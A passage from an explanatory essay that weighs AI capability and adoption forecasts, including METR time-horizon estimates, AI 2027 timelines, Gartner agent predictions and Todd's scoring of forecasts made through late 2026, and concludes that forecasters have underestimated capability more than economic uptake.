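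The forecast rests heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues used that estimate to calculate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. That surprise is a good reason to change the forecast, but much of the change depends on a single, partly redacted report about one company. In August, the group had said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its forecasts had barely moved and that it felt somewhat more confident in them.

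That August update also described a problem with using time horizons to predict automation. Nobody knows what horizon an agent would need before a company could do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The model here avoids part of this problem by covering one task at a time, but for the same reason it can't predict when a whole job will disappear.

Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. OpenAI has a less dramatic target: it aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

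In February, Epoch AI published one employee's forecasts of when an AI agent could do three of his tasks. He gave even odds that an agent would replicate a complex interactive website on its first try by late 2027, copy an article to two websites by mid-2028, and write a publishable article with two rounds of comments by late 2028 or early 2029. Copying the article takes him about two hours. Using METR's 27-hour horizon and the 40- to 100-fold gap for screen work, our formula puts the date of even odds for that task between May and October 2027, about a year before his. If agents still can't copy the article by early 2028, the formula's dates are probably too early for this kind of work.

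### Forecasts of how much employers will use

Gartner, a technology research firm, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and poor risk controls. It also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own by 2028, up from none in 2024, though people often cite the cancellation figure as a forecast that agents will fail. Both predictions could come true, since companies can cancel some projects and expand others. A 40% cancellation rate would be much lower than the 88% of agent pilots that failed to reach production in the research by Anaconda and Forrester.

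More sceptical forecasts concern the economy as a whole. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about 5% of work tasks within ten years, counting only those it could do profitably. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (a contributor to the Princeton reliability study) expect the economic effects to take decades, because organisations adapt slowly and safety concerns slow the use of AI where mistakes are serious. Their forecast doesn't depend on models staying weak, so rapid progress on benchmarks is little evidence against it.

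In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most had been too low. He had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

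Forecasts of use were closer. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and they used it for 5.7%. That is already above Acemoglu's ten-year estimate, though AI can help with a task without doing it profitably. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

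Famous predictions show a similar difference between capability and use. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five. The only one that came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was about capability. Three of the four misses were about use. They predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code and join the workforce as agents in 2025. Five predictions chosen for the attention they drew aren't a fair sample, and some of the misses were only early. At Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code by September 2026.

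Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though METR had since changed its tasks. *AI 2027* also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

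Forecasters have underestimated what AI can do far more often than they have underestimated how quickly it changes the economy. That record is a reason to lean towards the earlier dates for when agents will be ready to handle software repairs, refunds and tax advice. It is a much weaker reason to shorten the time allowed for testing and reorganisation.
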